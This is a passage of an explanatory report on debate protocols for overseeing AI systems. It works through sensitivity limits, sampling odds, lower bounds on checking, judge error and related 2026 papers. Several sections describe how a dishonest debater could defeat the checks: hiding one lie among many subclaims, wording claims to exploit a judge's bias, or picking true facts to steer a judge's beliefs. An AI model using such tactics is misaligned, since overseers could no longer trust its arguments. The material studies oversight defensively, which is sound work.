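Li and colleagues call the agreed rule a one-step aggregator. It takes a claim, a proposed split and the answers to the subclaims, and either returns an answer to the claim or rejects the split. Whenever it accepts a split, correct answers to the subclaims must give the correct answer to the claim. In this report's terms, it does both the sufficiency check and the recombination. It can reject a good split that is hard to verify, as long as it accepts most obviously valid ones. A debater who proposes a split that the aggregator rejects loses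 immediately.

### Working out the odds

The example of the 99 papers shows why a limit on sensitivity helps. If everyone has agreed that the claim is true exactly when at least 50 of the papers are correct and support it, then at most 49 papers meet that condition when the claim is false. Alice can choose how many papers she says support the claim, and the table shows how her choice affects Bob's chance of catching her when he picks one of those papers at random.

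| Papers that Alice says support the claim | Fewest she must be lying about | Bob's chance of picking a lie | Sensitivity of the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 60 | 11 | 18% | 5.5 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 80 | 31 | 39% | 2.6 |
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |

Alice would prefer to claim 50, because one lie among 50 papers is hard to find. With a limit of 4, she loses at once if she claims 50, so she has to claim at least 66. Bob then has about a one-in-four chance of finding a lie, even though he knows nothing about any of the papers.

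For other combining rules, the right odds are less obvious. Li and colleagues use a quantity called fractional block sensitivity, which they define with a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem. Call a set of subclaims critical if reversing Alice's answers to all of them would change the conclusion. Bob gives each subclaim *i* a weight *t*ᵢ, and solves this problem:

- minimise *t*₁ + *t*₂ + … + *t*_q
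- so that no weight is negative and the weights in every critical set add up to at least 1.

The smallest possible total weight is the sensitivity, ρ. Bob picks subclaim *i* with probability *t*ᵢ/ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false and the split is sound, her false answers must form a critical set, since correcting all of them would change the conclusion. Their weights add up to at least 1, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ without needing to know which set it is.

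When Alice claims 66 papers, every critical set includes at least 17 of them, so a weight of 1/17 on each of the 66 is enough, and the total is 66/17, or about 3.9. When she claims 50, each of them is critical by itself, so each needs a weight of 1 and the total is 50.

Bob can use a second form of the same problem to prove that a split is too sensitive. He gives weights to the critical sets instead of the subclaims and maximizes their total, while keeping the total weight of the sets containing any one subclaim to at most 1. This maximum always equals the minimum in the first form. For a claim of 50 papers, he can list each paper as its own critical set with a weight of 1. The total of 50 proves that the split breaks the limit, and checking it takes only addition.

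### Several levels of splitting

Bob has to pick a lie at every level for the debate to end on a false claim. With a sensitivity of 4 and five levels, the chance that he does is at least 1 in 4⁵, or 1 in 1,024. About 3,070 runs give a 95% chance of catching Alice at least once, whereas reading every leaf would mean checking 99⁵ of them, about 9.5 billion. If Alice were allowed to claim as few as 50 papers at each level, the chance of catching her in one run could be as low as 1 in about 312 million.

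The guarantee is stronger than the one for prover-estimator debate in several ways.

| | Prover-estimator debate | Li and colleagues' debate |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposes the split | Alice | Alice |
| Who chooses the subclaim to continue with | Alice | Bob, at random |
| What Bob has to do well | Estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true | Work out how the conclusion depends on the subclaims |
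| What holds if Alice lies | She does badly on average over many questions | Enough runs will very probably catch her on any question |
| Bob's best way to play | Depends on how Alice plays | The same whatever Alice does |

Bob can always play the same way, which addresses a worry raised in the Forum discussion. A commenter, Gurkenglas, asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the 2025 protocol assumes the debaters have similar abilities, and that a much stronger Alice could make arguments that Bob couldn't defend against. In the new protocol, Alice's strength doesn't matter, because Bob chooses at random and doesn't need to know anything about the subject.

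### Why no cleverer rule can do much better

Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol of this kind could require much less checking. If every split in a tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ, Bob and the judge together must examine around ρᵈ leaves to tell a true conclusion from a false one, where *d* is the number of levels. With a sensitivity of 4 and five levels, being right 95% of the time takes at least 922 leaves. This holds even if Bob is honest and he and the judge can see the entire tree from the start. If they examine fewer leaves, there is some small set that they will probably miss and whose answers would change the conclusion.

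The proof treats human judgment as a black box that can only be used by asking a question and getting an answer. It also assumes that the leaves are all different questions. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) do without a second debater in two situations. One is when the result would stay the same even if a small fraction of the human answers were wrong, which Li and colleagues point out is a special case of low sensitivity. The other is when the answers follow a simple algebraic pattern, which gives the checker something to use besides the individual answers.

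Li and colleagues doubt that results relying on algebraic structure could carry over to people, because someone would need to "read the code" behind a person's judgment. They think it might help that Bob can solve the same problems as Alice, but they don't yet know how to use this.

### The judgment that the rule is valid

All these odds depend on the one-step aggregator being right. If it accepts an unsound split, Alice can defend a false conclusion with subclaims that are all true. Bob's random choice then always lands on a true subclaim, and the judge always agrees with Alice, however many times the debate is run.

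The hospital committee's list, for example, has four subclaims and the conclusion needs all of them, so its sensitivity is 4, the same as for 66 of 99 papers. It would easily pass Bob's test and still lead the committee to approve a useless drug. Sensitivity measures how easily someone can hide a lie among the subclaims, and this list contained no lies.

Li and colleagues explicitly assume that a person can easily verify that the aggregator accepts only sound splits. The rule for the 99 papers looks simple, but if companies tend to publish only the trials that went well, most of the published papers could correctly support a drug that doesn't work. A person would have to think of this before the debate began, because the aggregator is the only part of these rules that nobody can object to.

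Requiring an extra subclaim could give Bob something to attack. Besides her 66 papers, Alice would have to claim that if most of the papers are correct and support the claim, then the claim is true. This resembles the side claims that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. The argument fails if this subclaim is false, so it needs a weight of 1 in the calculation, which raises the sensitivity from 3.9 to 4.9. Bob would pick it about one time in five. The increase in sensitivity is small, but the extra subclaim may be hard to split into questions that a person can judge.

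### People who make mistakes

The proofs for both kinds of debate define the correct answer to a leaf as whatever the human judge says, so an honest Alice predicts the judge's decision, mistakes included. This keeps the mathematics simple. It also means the rules can make the debate match human judgment but can't make it better than that.

In the Forum discussion, Charlie Steiner raised the concern that if people tend to find negative-sounding claims less likely, Alice, who writes and picks the subclaims, can word them to exploit that bias. Irving agreed that systematic bias is a serious issue. He separated the question of whether people would reach a safe conclusion if they worked through the entire tree from whether the debate reproduces that conclusion. Bias can lead people to an unsafe conclusion even if they work through the entire tree. He gave the example of using AI systems to do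 safety research, since "people love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work".

Random mistakes by the judge are easier to handle. If the judge is wrong about 1% of leaves at random, an honest Alice will lose about 31 of 3,070 runs and a dishonest one only about three more, which is too small a difference to notice. But the judge could ask other people to recheck each leaf that went against Alice. That takes only about 30 extra judgments, and a lie should still look false when rechecked.

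*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) presents a theory that allows for slips. It involves one AI model and one person, with no opposing debater. In the paper's example, the model proposes a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. The organiser lists every condition the schedule must meet, such as no speaker being in two places at once, and checks items from the list at random. She rejects the schedule if any check fails and accepts it after enough checks pass.

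Let *q* be the highest chance that a correctly performed check passes a false claim, and *c* the lowest chance that the person performs the check correctly. Then the chance that a false claim passes is at most 1 − *c*(1 − *q*). Suppose there are ten requirements, so *q* is 0.9, and the organiser wants at most a 5% chance of accepting a false claim. If the model always supplies the right records, the formulas give these results.

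| How reliably she performs a check | Passes needed to accept | Guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 29 | 100% |
| 99.9% | 29 | 97% |
| 99% | 29 | 75% |
| 90% | 32 | 3% |

More checks make a false claim less likely to get through, but each one is another chance to reject a true claim by mistake. The last column is a minimum because some mistakes would do no harm. If each check had a one-in-four chance of exposing a false claim, as in the debate with 66 papers, 11 passes would be enough. If each check were also 99% reliable, the minimum chance of accepting a true claim would be about 90%.

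Zhang and colleagues leave it to users of the method to establish how reliable people are at a given kind of check. Their simulations used AI models in both roles, so they provide no figures for people. The organiser, rather than the untrusted party, chooses the split. She writes the list before the conversation starts, so the model can't influence what she checks. If she forgets to require that each room is large enough, the error bounds will still hold, but for a slightly different claim from the one she cares about.

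### True claims chosen for another purpose

Even if a debate always reaches the right verdict, the splitter still has some freedom. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that many different true arguments can support the same correct conclusion, and that a debater can choose among them to influence what the judge believes about something else. For example, an AI system reviewing a hundred drug trials could get every verdict right and each time pick the supporting facts that make one company look trustworthy. The rules would not penalise it, because it would win every debate honestly.

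Holland and colleagues studied a version of the 2023 debate in which Alice reports a probability at each step and the judge tolerates small errors. They show that she can shade her reports slightly without hurting her chance of winning. A slight bias passes very little information to the judge in one round, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose letting Bob test for small errors that keep pointing in the same direction over several rounds. This makes more work for the judge, and they claim only that it limits the strategy they studied.
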